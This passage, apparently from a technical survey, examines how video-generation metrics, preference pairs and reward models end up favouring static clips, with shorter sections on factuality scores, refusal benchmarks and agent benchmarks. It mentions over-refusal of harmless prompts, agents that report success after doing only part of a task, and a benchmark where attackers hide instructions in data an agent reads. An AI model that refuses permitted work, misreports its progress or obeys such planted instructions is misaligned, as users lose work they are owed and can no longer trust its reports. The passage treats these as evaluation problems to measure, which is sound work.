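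To remove this advantage, DEVIL groups videos by motion before averaging their quality. The preprint, *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024), divides the range of motion scores into 12 equal intervals, averages quality within each interval, and averages the 12 results. An empty interval counts as zero, so a model whose clips are all frozen can score at most 100/12, or about 8. The conference version uses 13 intervals.

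GEN-2 beats FreeNoise-Lavie on ordinary motion smoothness, 99.4 to 95.5, but loses on the version with 12 intervals, 49.7 to 71.7. The second pair of scores is almost exactly 6/12 and 9/12 of the first, which implies that GEN-2 filled six intervals and FreeNoise-Lavie nine. The new ranking therefore reflects how many levels of motion each model reached, since each model's smoothness in the intervals it filled was about the same as its ordinary score.

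Combining quality and coverage in this way creates a new loophole. A single chaotic clip with a quality of 60 would add 5 points if it fell in an empty interval. Reporting the number of filled intervals separately from the quality within them would expose such cases.

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MSBench*, recommend a similar separation for multi-shot videos. They test whether people, objects and backgrounds stay the same from one shot to the next. A system that ignores the request and produces a single shot can't be inconsistent between shots, so they give its video a zero for consistency. They also report the share of videos that could be scored. Hailuo 2.3 got 92.5 out of 100 for keeping people and objects consistent, but only 16.8% of the relevant videos had the two shots needed to judge this.

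A combined score would also hide which problem a system has. For background consistency, multiplying the share of scorable videos by their quality score gives 73.3 for Veo 3.1 and 72.9 for MultiShotMaster. But only 82.6% of Veo 3.1's videos were scorable, compared with 99.4% of MultiShotMaster's, and those that were scorable preserved the background better, scoring 88.7 compared with 73.3.

DEVIL's motion score has done less well on newer videos. Liao and colleagues reported correlations above 0.9 with human ratings, using held-out videos from the same six generators that they had used to set the weights. Huang, Liang and colleagues compared the score with five annotators' ratings of 218 videos from 14 newer systems:

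| Motion measure | Rank correlation across videos | Rank correlation across systems |
|---|---|---|
| DEVIL with its original weights | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| Optical flow alone | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| DEVIL's component measures with new weights | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The annotators' average rating had a reliability of 0.87, so disagreement among them can't explain the weak results. The components seem to contain useful information, but the original weights, which came from single-shot clips, didn't carry over to multi-shot videos. With only 14 systems, the correlations in the last column are imprecise. Even so, developers using a combined motion score on a new generator should first check the score against human ratings of that generator's videos.

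### Claims in text

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. To measure it, evaluators split the answer into short claims and check each one against a reference source. "I don't know" contains no claims, so its precision is 0/0 and the evaluator has to decide how to treat it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) averages precision only over the prompts that a model answers. A model can therefore raise its score by abstaining on subjects where its answers would be least accurate, so the paper also reports how often each model responds.

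Detail level, the number of correct claims, has the opposite weakness. It gives the null output zero, but it doesn't penalise false claims. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models*, combine the two in a score called F1@K. If an answer has T claims, of which S are correct, and a reader wants K correct claims, then

precision = S/T, recall = min(S/K, 1), and F1@K = 2 · precision · recall/(precision + recall).

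The score is zero if no claim is correct. With K = 50, an answer with 5 claims, all correct, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.18. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them correct, has a precision and recall of 0.8, so it scores 0.80.

In experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning raised precision but reduced the number of correct claims, so whether it improved the model depends on the metric. A rough calculation from the average precision and the average number of correct claims gives an F1@50 of 0.46 for the original model and 0.43 for the fine-tuned one. A similar calculation for their model trained with GRPO, from the average numbers of correct and false claims, gives about 0.67.

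F1@K can also reward guessing. While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Adding a claim that is correct with probability p raises the expected score whenever p is greater than S/(T + K), which is half the current score. An answer that scores 0.80 can thus gain from a claim that is only 41% likely to be true. Once the answer has K correct claims, a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more reliable than the average of the existing claims.

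K also has to suit the question. With K = 50, a correct one-claim answer to a question about someone's date of birth scores only 0.04. F1@K is zero for every answer without a correct claim, so "I don't know" scores the same as 20 false claims. On questions the model may be unable to answer, evaluators need to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

### Refusals

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process on a computer. Another 200 prompts use similar wording for requests that a model should refuse, for example by making a person the target.

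The refusal rates for the two sets have to stay separate. If an evaluator pooled all 450 prompts, a model that refused everything would score 44% and one that never refused would score 56%, although neither can tell the two kinds of request apart. Over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request, can occur only on the 250 harmless prompts.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea on a larger scale. Language models rewrote harmful requests into prompts meant to sound harmful but be safe to answer, and other models filtered out those that were still harmful, leaving about 80,000. The benchmark has a harder subset of about 1,000 prompts and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. Automatic generation makes it easier to cover many topics, but if the filter misses a harmful prompt, a justified refusal counts as an error.

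Later tests address other gaps. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 categories of sensitive topic and includes a test set checked by people. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) marks the words in each prompt that are likely to trigger a refusal, so developers can see what a model is reacting to. It also tests models in multi-turn conversations, where an earlier message may show that a request is harmless.

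The simplest way to count refusals is to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I can't help", but this wrongly includes answers that apologise and then help. It also misses replies that change the subject without openly refusing. A language model can judge the whole reply instead, but it is slower and also makes errors. *XSTest* distinguishes full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. Partial refusal matters here because fine-tuning may replace open refusals with vague advice that is hardly more useful.

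### Tasks for agents

An agent that takes no action can't delete the wrong file or leak a password. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on tasks such as handling email and bank payments. In some runs, an attacker has hidden instructions in the data that the agent reads. An idle agent would look perfectly secure because it never follows those instructions, so the benchmark also measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack.

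Evaluators can best judge completion from the final state of the files or accounts, because an agent can report success after doing only part of the job. The number of steps is a poor substitute, since a long run may just repeat the same failed command. For long tasks, evaluators can check each required result separately, which shows whether the agent stopped halfway.

Evaluators need to count two kinds of inactivity separately. An unneeded refusal is one where the agent was able and allowed to do the task. An unneeded clarifying question asks for something the agent already knows or could easily look up. Evaluators can test for such questions by writing two versions of a task, such as one that asks the agent to book the 9:40 train to Leeds on 3 May and another that leaves out the date. An agent that always asks for the date does well only on the version that omits it.

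The test also needs a person or program to answer the agent's questions. Otherwise, a sensible question ends the run and looks the same as a refusal. With a simulated user, evaluators can record both whether the agent finished the task and how many times it interrupted the user.

### Reporting defects and activity together

In every medium, developers should report defects and activity together and break both down by the kind of output requested. Suppose half the prompts in a video test set are for still scenes and half are for action, and the original generator has an average flow of 3 pixels on the still scenes and 9 on the action scenes. After fine-tuning, model A averages 1 on the still scenes and 9 on the action scenes, while model B averages 3 and 7. Overall average flow fell from 6 to 5 for both models, but model A probably removed flicker from scenes that should be still, while model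 B slowed down the action that users asked for.

If both models also have half as many defects as before, model B needs a further check. Its developers can compare its action scenes with clips from the original generator that have equally little motion. If those clips have just as few defects, model B improved because its scenes have less motion.

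## Preference pairs and curated clips that reduce motion in video

Developers usually build a preference pair for DPO by having a video generator make two clips for the same prompt from different random noise, so the clips differ in how much they move as well as in how well the model drew them. For a prompt about a juggler, one clip may show clean hands that barely move, while the other shows a full juggling pattern but a hand with six fingers. An annotator who rejects the clip with the extra finger also marks the slower clip as the winner. Even if the labels favor slower clips only modestly, DPO can amplify that bias into a large loss of motion.

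### Ordinary pairs

Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a text-to-video model. They took 30,000 prompts that called for demanding movement, such as a figure skater's leap, and generated two five-second clips for each. Two annotators compared each pair on visual quality, consistency over time and match with the prompt, and a reviewer corrected their errors. The annotators considered the amount of motion only so far as the prompt asked for it. Wu and colleagues then used the roughly 10,000 pairs with a clear winner for DPO.

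Dynamic degree fell from 84.2 to 80.3 on VideoJAM-bench, which has 128 prompts with difficult motion, and from 83.7 to 72.6 on MotionBench, a set of 419 prompts that Wu and colleagues put together. They generated five clips per prompt, so the drop on VideoJAM-bench is about 25 of 640 clips, which is weak evidence by itself. The drop on MotionBench is about 230 of 2,095 clips.

Most other scores improved. VBench's imaging quality rose by about five points on both sets of prompts. Wu and colleagues also used the reward model from Xu, Huang and colleagues' *VisionReward* (2024), which answers 64 yes-or-no questions about a video and gives separate scores for aspects such as visual quality and motion. On VideoJAM-bench, the visual quality score rose from 0.19 to 0.37, while the motion score fell from 0.68 to 0.54. The motion score therefore fell by about a fifth, while dynamic degree fell by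 only 5%. This would be expected if many clips slowed down but still passed the threshold for dynamic degree.

### Pairs with the same motion

The remedy in *DenseDPO* starts from a real clip x that fits the prompt. Wu and colleagues mix it with two different samples of noise,

x⁰ = (1 − η)x + ηε⁰ and x¹ = (1 − η)x + ηε¹,

where η is a random value between 0.65 and 0.8, the same for both copies. The model then removes the noise from each copy. Diffusion models settle large movements in their early steps and local details in later ones. Since the copies enter the process partway through, both largely keep the real clip's movement, while the model redraws hands, faces and textures differently in each. The annotators can then compare two juggling clips with much the same throws.

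Wu and colleagues also tried a different η for each copy. Annotators usually preferred the copy that kept more of the real clip, and DPO quickly reached a low loss on these pairs, but the videos didn't improve. Wu and colleagues suspect the model learned to recognise statistical traces of the different η values.

In StructuralDPO, the simpler version of the method, annotators gave each matched pair one label for the whole clip. StructuralDPO preserved most of the motion but improved visual quality less than ordinary DPO did, and its frames of the popping dancer were oversaturated.

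Wu and colleagues trace the weaker quality to the parts of the picture that both clips share. DPO's opposite effects on the winner and the loser should cancel where the clips are alike. But an artefact in one corner of the loser also increases the model's error in the intact areas around it. Larger errors have steeper gradients under a squared loss, so the loser has more influence in those areas. The model then gets worse at drawing them.

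The paper tested part of this argument on Flux, an image generator, by blurring a central patch in 5,195 real photographs. The model's error rose outside the patch too, and rose further with stronger blur. This supports the proposed cause, although the test used still images and involved no DPO training.

The full method, DenseDPO, has annotators label each second separately. Suppose a hand is deformed during the first three seconds of one copy, and a face melts in the last second of the other. Annotators giving a single label would probably choose the copy with the melting face, and the model would be trained to imitate all of it, including the melting. With a label for each second, the model learns from whichever copy is better at that point. In more than 60% of the pairs, each copy was better in some seconds.

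Let e_f(x) be the model's denoising error on segment f of clip x, minus the reference model's error on the same segment. The loss is

L = −log σ( −β Σ_f l_f [e_f(x⁰) − e_f(x¹)] ),

where l_f is +1 if x⁰ is better in that segment and −1 if x¹ is better. Tied segments don't count. More than 80% of pairs had at least one segment with a clear winner, whereas only about a third had a clear winner overall. Labelling 10,000 pairs by the second took about as long as labelling 30,000 whole pairs.

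| Model | Dynamic degree, VideoJAM-bench | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | Visual quality, VideoJAM-bench | Visual quality, MotionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.2 | 83.7 | 0.192 | 0.112 |
| SFT | 83.3 | 84.9 | 0.205 | 0.105 |
| Ordinary DPO | 80.3 | 72.6 | 0.371 | 0.172 |
| StructuralDPO | 84.7 | 80.0 | 0.341 | 0.152 |
| DenseDPO | 85.4 | 84.7 | 0.376 | 0.179 |

The benefit of the shorter segments doesn't seem to come from more careful annotators. When Wu and colleagues trained on a single majority vote of each pair's segment labels, the results were close to StructuralDPO's. When they instead reversed 40% of the segment labels at random, visual quality on VideoJAM-bench fell from 0.376 to 0.250, but dynamic degree fell only from 85.4 to 84.3. This fits the idea that labels on matched pairs carry information about quality but very little about motion.

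The comparison between ordinary DPO and StructuralDPO comes closest to isolating the effect of unequal motion, since both used the same prompts, labelling process and loss. But StructuralDPO's matched clips took their motion from real footage, so its winners probably moved more than those of ordinary DPO. Some of the preserved motion may come from imitating these livelier winners. Developers could test this by choosing pairs of ordinary generated clips that happen to have equal motion.

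DenseDPO needs a real clip for every prompt, but it can work without human annotators. Labels from OpenAI's o3 model matched human labels on only 53% of five-second clips, barely better than chance, but on 70% of one-second segments. Training on o3's segment labels for all 55,000 clips in the collection gave a visual quality score of 0.368 on VideoJAM-bench, almost the same as training on human labels for 10,000 clips.

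### Frozen copies and learned weights

A reward model trained on human choices can learn the same bias. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 of their generated clips, made a frozen copy of each by repeating one frame, and scored both versions with two reward models. VisionReward gave the frozen copy the higher score in 68 to 71% of cases, depending on which frame they repeated. The other, VideoReward, did so in only 18 to 20%.

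The original clips had faults too, and freezing a clip removes every fault in its motion. Some of VisionReward's choices were therefore correct by a standard that counts only defects. But the prompts called for vigorous movement, which a frozen clip can't show.

The two models combine their separate scores differently. VideoReward takes a plain average. VisionReward's total is

R = Σ w_i a_i,

where a_i is 1 if the answer to question i is yes and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues chose the weights w_i to predict which video people preferred in 1,795 generated pairs. According to Wu and colleagues, people's preferences in that work were negatively correlated with object movement, and the fitted weights carried this into the total.

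When Xu and colleagues use VisionReward to build pairs for DPO, they keep a pair only if the winner scores at least as high as the loser on every aspect, so that training doesn't improve one aspect at the expense of another. Whether this preserves motion depends on how the scoring questions are weighted. If questions about movement have negative weights, the clip with more movement gets the lower motion score, and the filter discards the pairs in which that clip is the winner.

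### Changing the weight of each clip

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, kept pairs with unequal motion and changed how much each clip counts. They trained a reward model to assess each aspect of a video before giving an overall verdict, and found a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality. Let d be the winner's score for object motion minus the loser's, plus the same difference for camera motion. The weights for the winner and the loser are

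w_w = 0.5 + σ(d) and w_l = 2 − w_w,

and the loss is

L = −log σ( −β [w_w e(winner) − w_l e(loser)] ),

where e is again the denoising error relative to the reference model. If the clips have equal motion scores, both weights are 1 and the method is the same as ordinary DPO. If the winner's combined motion score is lower by 2, its weight drops to 0.62 and the loser's rises to 1.38.

The lower weight makes the model imitate a slow winner less, as Yang and colleagues intended. But the higher weight on the loser pushes the model away from the livelier clip more strongly than ordinary DPO would. The two weights add up to 2 for every pair, so the formula does not reduce a biased pair's total influence. It does give lively winners more weight than slow ones, so it could still preserve motion if imitating winners affects motion more than avoiding losers does.

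In tests on VideoCrafter2, an open text-to-video model, motion did recover:

| Training | Dynamic degree | Smoothness | Subject consistency | VBench total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 80.4 |
| SFT on winning clips | 40.1 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 78.5 |
| VideoDPO | 32.6 | 92.2 | 95.7 | 81.9 |
| McSc, object motion only | 40.6 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 83.2 |
| McSc, camera motion only | 38.7 | 95.3 | 96.8 | 82.8 |
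| McSc, both | 43.3 | 97.9 | 97.2 | 84.0 |

McSc improved on the original model in every column, so these scores show no loss in other dimensions. It scored almost 11 points higher than VideoDPO in dynamic degree, but the weights don't account for that whole gap, because the two methods also used different labels. VideoDPO, the earlier method, ranks clips by a combination of automatic quality scores. The three versions of McSc give a cleaner comparison because they share the same reward model. Using both kinds of motion instead of one raised dynamic degree by 2.7 or 4.6 points, depending on which one was used alone. For a second generator, Wan2.1, the VBench total rose from 84.0 to 85.7, but the total can rise without any increase in motion.

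### SFT without preference labels

SFT involves no losing clips and no charge for artefacts, yet it can still reduce motion.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, which animates a still image, on about 4,000 short real clips from the DAVIS 2017 collection. Dynamic degree fell from 0.67 to 0.33, while VBench's appearance scores rose from 83.7 to 85.1 and Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) improved from 396 to 323. The clips used to calculate FVD also came from DAVIS 2017, so a model could improve its FVD just by learning the look of that collection.

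The same happened with Wan2.2, a larger model that generates video from an image and a text prompt. After SFT on clips of objects melting, tearing and deforming in other ways, a separate motion score fell from 2.96 to 1.94, while FVD improved from 285 to 151. VisionReward's total also rose, from 3.57 to 3.75, even though the share of its motion questions answered "yes" fell from 45% to 37%.

Ye and colleagues point out that the standard training loss for these models has no explicit incentive to preserve the amount of motion. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that faithfully reproduced real clips would reproduce their motion as well. SFT also had much less effect on motion in other experiments:

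| Generator | Clips used for SFT | Motion measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' text-to-video model | 55,000 real clips, filtered for movement | Dynamic degree, MotionBench | 83.7 | 84.9 |
| VideoCrafter2 | Winning generated clips | Dynamic degree, VBench | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 4,000 real clips | Dynamic degree, VBench | 67 | 33 |
| Wan2.2 | Real clips of deforming objects | Motion score | 2.96 | 1.94 |

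The large losses occurred in the two generators that start from an image. A model that already has the opening frame can get much of the next one right by copying it, which may make stillness easier to learn. But the training clips also differed, and only Wu and colleagues are known to have selected theirs for vigorous movement. Developers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning one generator on two sets of clips that are equally clean but differ in how much motion they show.

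The first row shows that SFT on the curated clips left the motion of the model used in DenseDPO almost unchanged, so the drop after ordinary DPO must have come from the preference pairs or from how DPO used them.

### Rewarding realistic motion

To keep motion during fine-tuning, Ye and colleagues trained two networks to distinguish real clips from generated ones by their movement. The short-term network uses the change in brightness that the estimated motion does not account for. It learns what this change normally looks like in real footage rather than minimising it, which had produced static video. The long-term network uses the speed and visibility of 1,024 randomly chosen points tracked through the clip. The reward from each network is its estimate of the log odds that the clip is real.

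The method, called SHIFT, minimises

A · ‖error on a generated clip‖² + ‖error on a real clip‖²,

where both errors are denoising errors and A is the generated clip's reward minus the average reward of its batch. The model therefore learns to reproduce its own clips with above-average motion and to avoid those with below-average motion. The second term is ordinary SFT and serves as an anchor, to keep the model's output close to real video.

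To help the anchor work, SHIFT uses the same noise level for both terms at each step, because heavy noise mainly affects movement and light noise affects detail. It also helps the anchor by continually retraining the two networks on the model's latest clips, which makes it harder for the model to exploit a fixed flaw in the networks.

Ye and colleagues tested the parts separately on Stable Video Diffusion:

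| Version | Appearance | VBench motion | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.7 | 85.9 | 4.39 | 396 |
| Short-term reward alone | 81.6 | 91.0 | 4.29 | 503 |
| Short-term reward, shared noise levels | 82.5 | 87.2 | 3.75 | 472 |
| Both rewards, shared noise levels | 82.5 | 89.3 | 4.14 | 460 |
| Full method | 83.6 | 87.0 | 4.35 | 402 |

The short-term reward alone gave the highest VBench motion average but worsened appearance and FVD. That average combines dynamic degree with scores for smoothness and lack of flicker. Those two scores cannot exceed 100, so an average of 91.0 means dynamic degree rose from 67 to at least 73. Yet the separate motion score fell slightly. Since dynamic degree depends on the fastest pixels, small patches of shimmering texture could raise it without much real movement. Ye and colleagues describe this kind of shortcut and found that the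 long-term reward helped prevent it.

A smaller short-term network was even easier to exploit. With it, VBench motion reached 94.7 and the motion score 5.66, but appearance fell to 77.3 and FVD worsened to 636. Training against a reward for motion can therefore harm a generator in the opposite direction from SFT, by increasing motion while degrading appearance.

In the main comparison, the full method scored almost the same as the original model, with 83.69 against 83.68 for appearance, 4.40 against 4.39 for motion, and 396.5 against 395.9 for FVD. SHIFT avoided SFT's loss of motion but also lost nearly all of SFT's gains in appearance and FVD, and it took about two and a half times as long per epoch. It is therefore unclear how much of the preserved motion is due to the rewards and how much to the model changing very little. A run with the same number of updates but no rewards would help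 answer this.

### Real winners and damaged copies

Another way to avoid a bias towards slow clips is to make every winner a real video and every loser a damaged copy of it. This needs no annotators, and the copy should have roughly the same motion as the original.

In *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2025) made damaged copies of real clips by playing them backwards, shuffling blocks of frames, or adding blur, colour shifts or noise. They then trained CogVideoX-2B, an open text-to-video model, with DPO on pairs of real and damaged clips, plus an SFT term on the real clips.

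These edits have different effects on motion. A reversed clip contains as much movement as the original, so preferring the original can't train the model to generate less movement. Shuffling creates sudden jumps, and noise that varies from frame to frame creates flicker. In both cases the loser changes more between frames than the winner, so training on these pairs could make the model's videos change less from frame to frame.

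Thirty people rated the results from 1 to 5. Motion quality rose from 2.32 for the original model to 3.93, compared with 2.92 for SFT alone. Cheng and colleagues describe the SFT model's clips as nearly static in their examples and blame limited motion in the training data. Yet participants rated the SFT model's motion above the original's, even though they were asked to consider whether a video was almost static. The ratings combine the amount of motion with its smoothness and plausibility, so they can't show whether SFT reduced the amount of motion.

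In *Mind the Generative Details*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the generator itself to damage real clips. Their method, LocalDPO, adds heavy noise to a random region of a clip and has the generator redraw it, while the rest stays the same. The main loss counts only the redrawn region, which avoids the problem StructuralDPO had with shared areas. However, the method also includes an ordinary DPO loss over the whole frame and a small SFT term.

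The choice of loser clearly affected the results. When Huang and colleagues paired the real clips with locally redrawn losers, the overall score was 7.86. With entirely generated losers it was 7.78, no better than the 7.79 from ordinary DPO. They attribute this lack of improvement to the wide gap between real and generated video. As with Wu and colleagues' unequal values of η, the model may be able to tell winners from losers by traces that have little to do with visible faults.

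LocalDPO improved imaging quality for all three generators tested, on both sets of prompts. Motion quality, as scored by VideoReward, fell on both sets for CogVideoX-2B, rose on both for the larger CogVideoX-5B, and for Wan2.1 stayed level on one and rose on the other. SFT on the same 63,000 clips lowered the motion score in all six comparisons. The developers had filtered out shaky footage, which may have removed some vigorous movement too. But VideoReward's motion score doesn't separate how much a clip moves from how well it moves, which is why Wu and colleagues did not use it in their own evaluation.

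Huang and colleagues also report beating DenseDPO, but their version of it used clips from different random seeds. It left out the partly noised copies of one real clip that give DenseDPO's pairs equal motion.

A cleaner test of damaged copies would use only reversed clips as losers and leave out the SFT term. The two clips in each pair would then have the same dynamic degree, so a difference in their amount of motion could not explain any loss of motion after training.

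## Reward models that score suppressed motion above real motion

Developers can also use damaged copies of a clip to test a reward model before they train a generator on it. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, testing rewards for video editing, in which a model changes an existing video according to a written instruction. If the instruction is to turn a walking woman's coat red, she should keep walking as she did in the source video.

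### The motion ladder

Li and colleagues made three copies of each edited clip, all the same length as the original. Hold-2 keeps every second frame and shows it twice. Hold-4 keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times. The frozen copy repeats the first frame throughout. The original and its copies form a motion ladder. A reward model scores all four clips, and its capture rate is the share of cases in which one of the copies scores highest. Random scores would give a capture rate of 75%, because three of the four clips are copies.

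The main test used 120 edits by eight models from VE-Bench, a collection of edits with human ratings:

| Score | Capture rate |
|---|---|
| Composite of automatic metrics | 97% |
| Composite without its temporal metrics | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, total | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality only | 98% |
| VideoReward, text alignment only | 22% |

VideoScore, a reward model trained on human ratings, and VideoReward's total score both rank the motion-suppressed copies above the originals at close to the random rate. These two results suggest a failure to detect suppressed motion more than a strong preference for it. The composite and VideoReward's motion-quality score, however, are consistently higher for the copies.

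The composite measures how well the edit follows the instruction, how well it preserves the source and how consistent it is over time. The appearance measures barely change along the ladder, so most of the problem comes from the two temporal metrics, each of which gives a capture rate of 100% by itself.

One of them, warping error, uses the estimated motion to shift each frame's pixels onto the next frame and measures the remaining difference. The average error was 33.2 for the originals, 23.4 for hold-2, 16.1 for hold-4 and 0.03 for the frozen copies. In hold-2, about half of the steps between frames have no error because the frames are identical, while the other half cover twice the usual time. If the error doubled over those longer steps, the average would stay the same. Judging from the averages, it rose by only about 40%, so repeating frames lowered the average. The other temporal metric,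 which compares neighbouring frames using features from an image network, also improves at each stage from the originals to the frozen copies.

VideoReward's motion-quality score is harder to explain. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, trained the model on 182,000 comparisons, with separate judgments of visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. They instructed annotators judging motion quality to look for clear movement and avoid still scenes. Yet in Li and colleagues' test, the average motion-quality score rose from −0.65 for the originals to −0.13 for the frozen copies. Text alignment fell from −0.17 to −0.76, roughly offsetting that gain in the total score.

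VideoReward's motion-quality score was higher for hold-2 than for the original in 89% of pairs. VideoReward receives only two frames per second, so it could miss much of the repetition in hold-2, but that would make it score the two clips about equally. The way Liu and colleagues built their training pairs explains the result better, and also helps explain what people prefer.

### Why people reject these copies but often choose slow clips

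Li and colleagues showed 25 people original edits side by side with altered versions and asked which better carried out the instruction. They collected 500 votes on clips from 30 source videos. People chose the original over hold-2 in 96% of votes and over hold-4 in 98%. They also chose it every time over a clip that moved the original's first frame using motion from an unrelated video. The composite matched the majority's choice on only 23% of the hold-2 pairs, and VideoReward's motion-quality score matched it on 20%.

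These votes seem to conflict with annotators' tendency to favour slow clips when they compare two separately generated videos. The difference lies in what else varies between the clips. Suppose a person values each unit of motion at m and subtracts c for each defect. If one clip has Δa less motion and ΔD fewer defects than the other, the person prefers the slower clip when

c · ΔD > m · Δa.

Separately generated clips can easily satisfy this condition, as when the slow juggler has normal hands and the fast one has an extra finger. But every frame in hold-2 comes from the original clip, so any deformed hand is likely to remain, and the repeated frames add a stutter. The same person can therefore choose the slow juggler and reject hold-2.

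Liu and colleagues always paired clips from two different generators, so the amount of motion varied along with other properties. Yang and colleagues found that clips with less motion tend to have higher visual quality, so a reward model can learn from such pairs to treat low motion as a sign of a good clip. It may then apply this rule to matched pairs, where the rule is wrong. This explanation fits VideoReward's results, but testing it directly would require retraining VideoReward on matched pairs.

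In the human study, however, voters may have rejected Hold-2 because of its stutter rather than a loss of motion. Hold-2 isn't slower than the original, because a person crossing the frame covers the same distance in the same time, but in bigger jumps. A better test of voters' preference for motion would compare each original with a smoothly slowed copy that has equally clean frames.

The prompt also affects how a reward model scores a frozen copy. In Wu and colleagues' test, VideoReward scored frozen copies above the originals in at most 20% of cases, compared with 57% for Li and colleagues' edits. Wu and colleagues' prompts asked for vigorous movement. An instruction to recolour a coat doesn't mention movement, so freezing the video probably lowers the text-alignment score less.

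### Little trace of stutter in the features

Li and colleagues also examined a reward model of their own, based on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B and trained on human ratings of about 7,700 edits. They took the features from just before the model's final scoring layer and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the features, to tell originals from altered copies. Each time, they tested the probe on a source video left out of its training.

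The probe distinguished originals from frozen copies with 96.2% accuracy. For hold-2 and hold-4, accuracy was 52.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 47 to 59%, which includes chance. The frozen copies' average features were almost 14 times as far from the originals' as the hold-2 features were.

This result makes sense if the features mainly describe what is in the frames. A hold-2 clip shows the same coat, street and person in the same order as the original. The ratings used to train the model also came from ordinary edits, so training may have done little to make it represent repeated frames. A more complex classifier or more training clips might still recover this information, so the probe doesn't prove that it is absent.

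Further training on ladder pairs did not solve the problem. The model scored originals above frozen copies in 73% of cases, up from 57%, but it still scored the original above hold-2 in only 47%. A commercial vision-language model used as a judge had a similar weakness. On a scale of 1 to 7, it gave edits by the UniVideo model an average of 5.29, their hold-2 copies 5.38 and their frozen copies 3.71.

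A reward that can't detect stutter fails to protect motion if something else in training reduces it, while a reward that favours stutter pushes the generator to reduce motion.

### When a biased score becomes a biased generator

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned two generators, UniVideo and CogVideoX-2B, to raise different rewards. They backpropagated each reward's gradient through the last denoising step to adjust the generator. They did this separately for each source video.

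| Reward used for fine-tuning | Change in motion, UniVideo | Change in motion, CogVideoX-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | −61% | +19% |
| VideoScore | −21% | −42% |
| Reward based on optical flow | −35% | −88% |
| Repaired reward | +1% | +9% |

The UniVideo figures cover only the sources whose edits initially had real movement. Across all UniVideo sources, the composite reduced motion by 28%. The samples are small. CogVideoX-2B had eight sources, and that UniVideo subset apparently had only six, judging by the significance test Li and colleagues report. On UniVideo, the composite also improved the match between frames and instruction as motion fell, so a developer who tracked only the reward and text alignment would have seen progress.

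Li and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection, which generates several edits and keeps the one with the highest score, and found no comparable loss of motion. This method can choose only from clips the generator already makes, and the candidates did not resemble the ladder's altered copies. Fine-tuning can change the generator gradually in whatever direction raises the score. Optimising the starting noise of a single clip can change that clip in the same way, and doing so under the composite reduced motion by 55%.

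A reward biased against motion therefore makes a generator produce less of it when the optimisation method can steer the generator towards calmer clips and reducing motion is an easy way to raise the score. Both conditions depend on the generator as well as the reward. In CogVideoX-2B, for example, the composite's appearance metrics might have favoured changes that added motion, although Li and colleagues don't establish the reason. LongCat-Video's developers also found that reward training produced static videos, and countered this by combining several rewards.

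The ladder didn't predict which reward would reduce motion most in training. VideoScore was close to random on the ladder but reduced CogVideoX-2B's motion by 42%, while the composite had a capture rate of 97% and increased motion. Agreement with human ratings is no safeguard either, since the composite's rank correlation with people's ratings of unaltered edits was 0.55, higher than VideoReward's 0.46. Developers can use the ladder as an early warning that takes little compute, but they also need a short training run on the generator itself, with motion measured separately from the reward.

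### Giving the reward model frame differences

To repair their reward model, Li and colleagues gave it a second input that shows how each frame differs from the next:

Δ_t = tanh(x_{t+1} − x_t),

where x_t holds the colour values of frame t. The tanh function limits very large differences. In hold-2, every second difference is zero, so the repetition is easy to detect. The model combines this input with its ordinary picture features at an early layer, before later layers can discard the information.

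Li and colleagues then trained the model on pairs in which the original edit always won. Some losers were hold-2, hold-4 and frozen copies. Others had fake motion, made by randomly shifting each frame by up to six pixels and rotating it by up to two degrees, independently of its neighbours. These shaking clips change a great deal from frame to frame, so a reward that simply favoured change would score them above the originals.

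The training also included a distillation anchor, which kept the new scores correlated with those of the unmodified reward model on ordinary edits. Its purpose was to stop the model from becoming a motion detector that had forgotten other aspects of quality. Removing one part at a time shows what each contributed:

| Version | Prefers original to hold-2 | Rejects shaking clips | Rank correlation with human ratings |
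|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | 0.56 |
| Without fake-motion losers | 100% | 53% | 0.49 |
| Without distillation anchor | 87% | 100% | 0.40 |

On VE-Bench, the complete model's capture rate was 0%, with a confidence interval reaching only 3.1%. It also preferred the original when Li and colleagues froze the middle of a clip (91% of cases), added short freezes at random (100%), or slowed the clip fivefold by blending neighbouring frames (95%). None of these alterations appeared in training. The slowed clips are the most informative test because they contain no runs of identical frames, so the model can't rely on zero differences between frames, but it may still have detected the blending.

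The model had more trouble with motion that was smooth but wrong. When it compared original clips with versions that borrowed their motion from another video, it preferred the original 77% of the time, while every human vote went to the original. Randomly shaken clips are apparently too crude as examples to teach a model everything that makes motion wrong.

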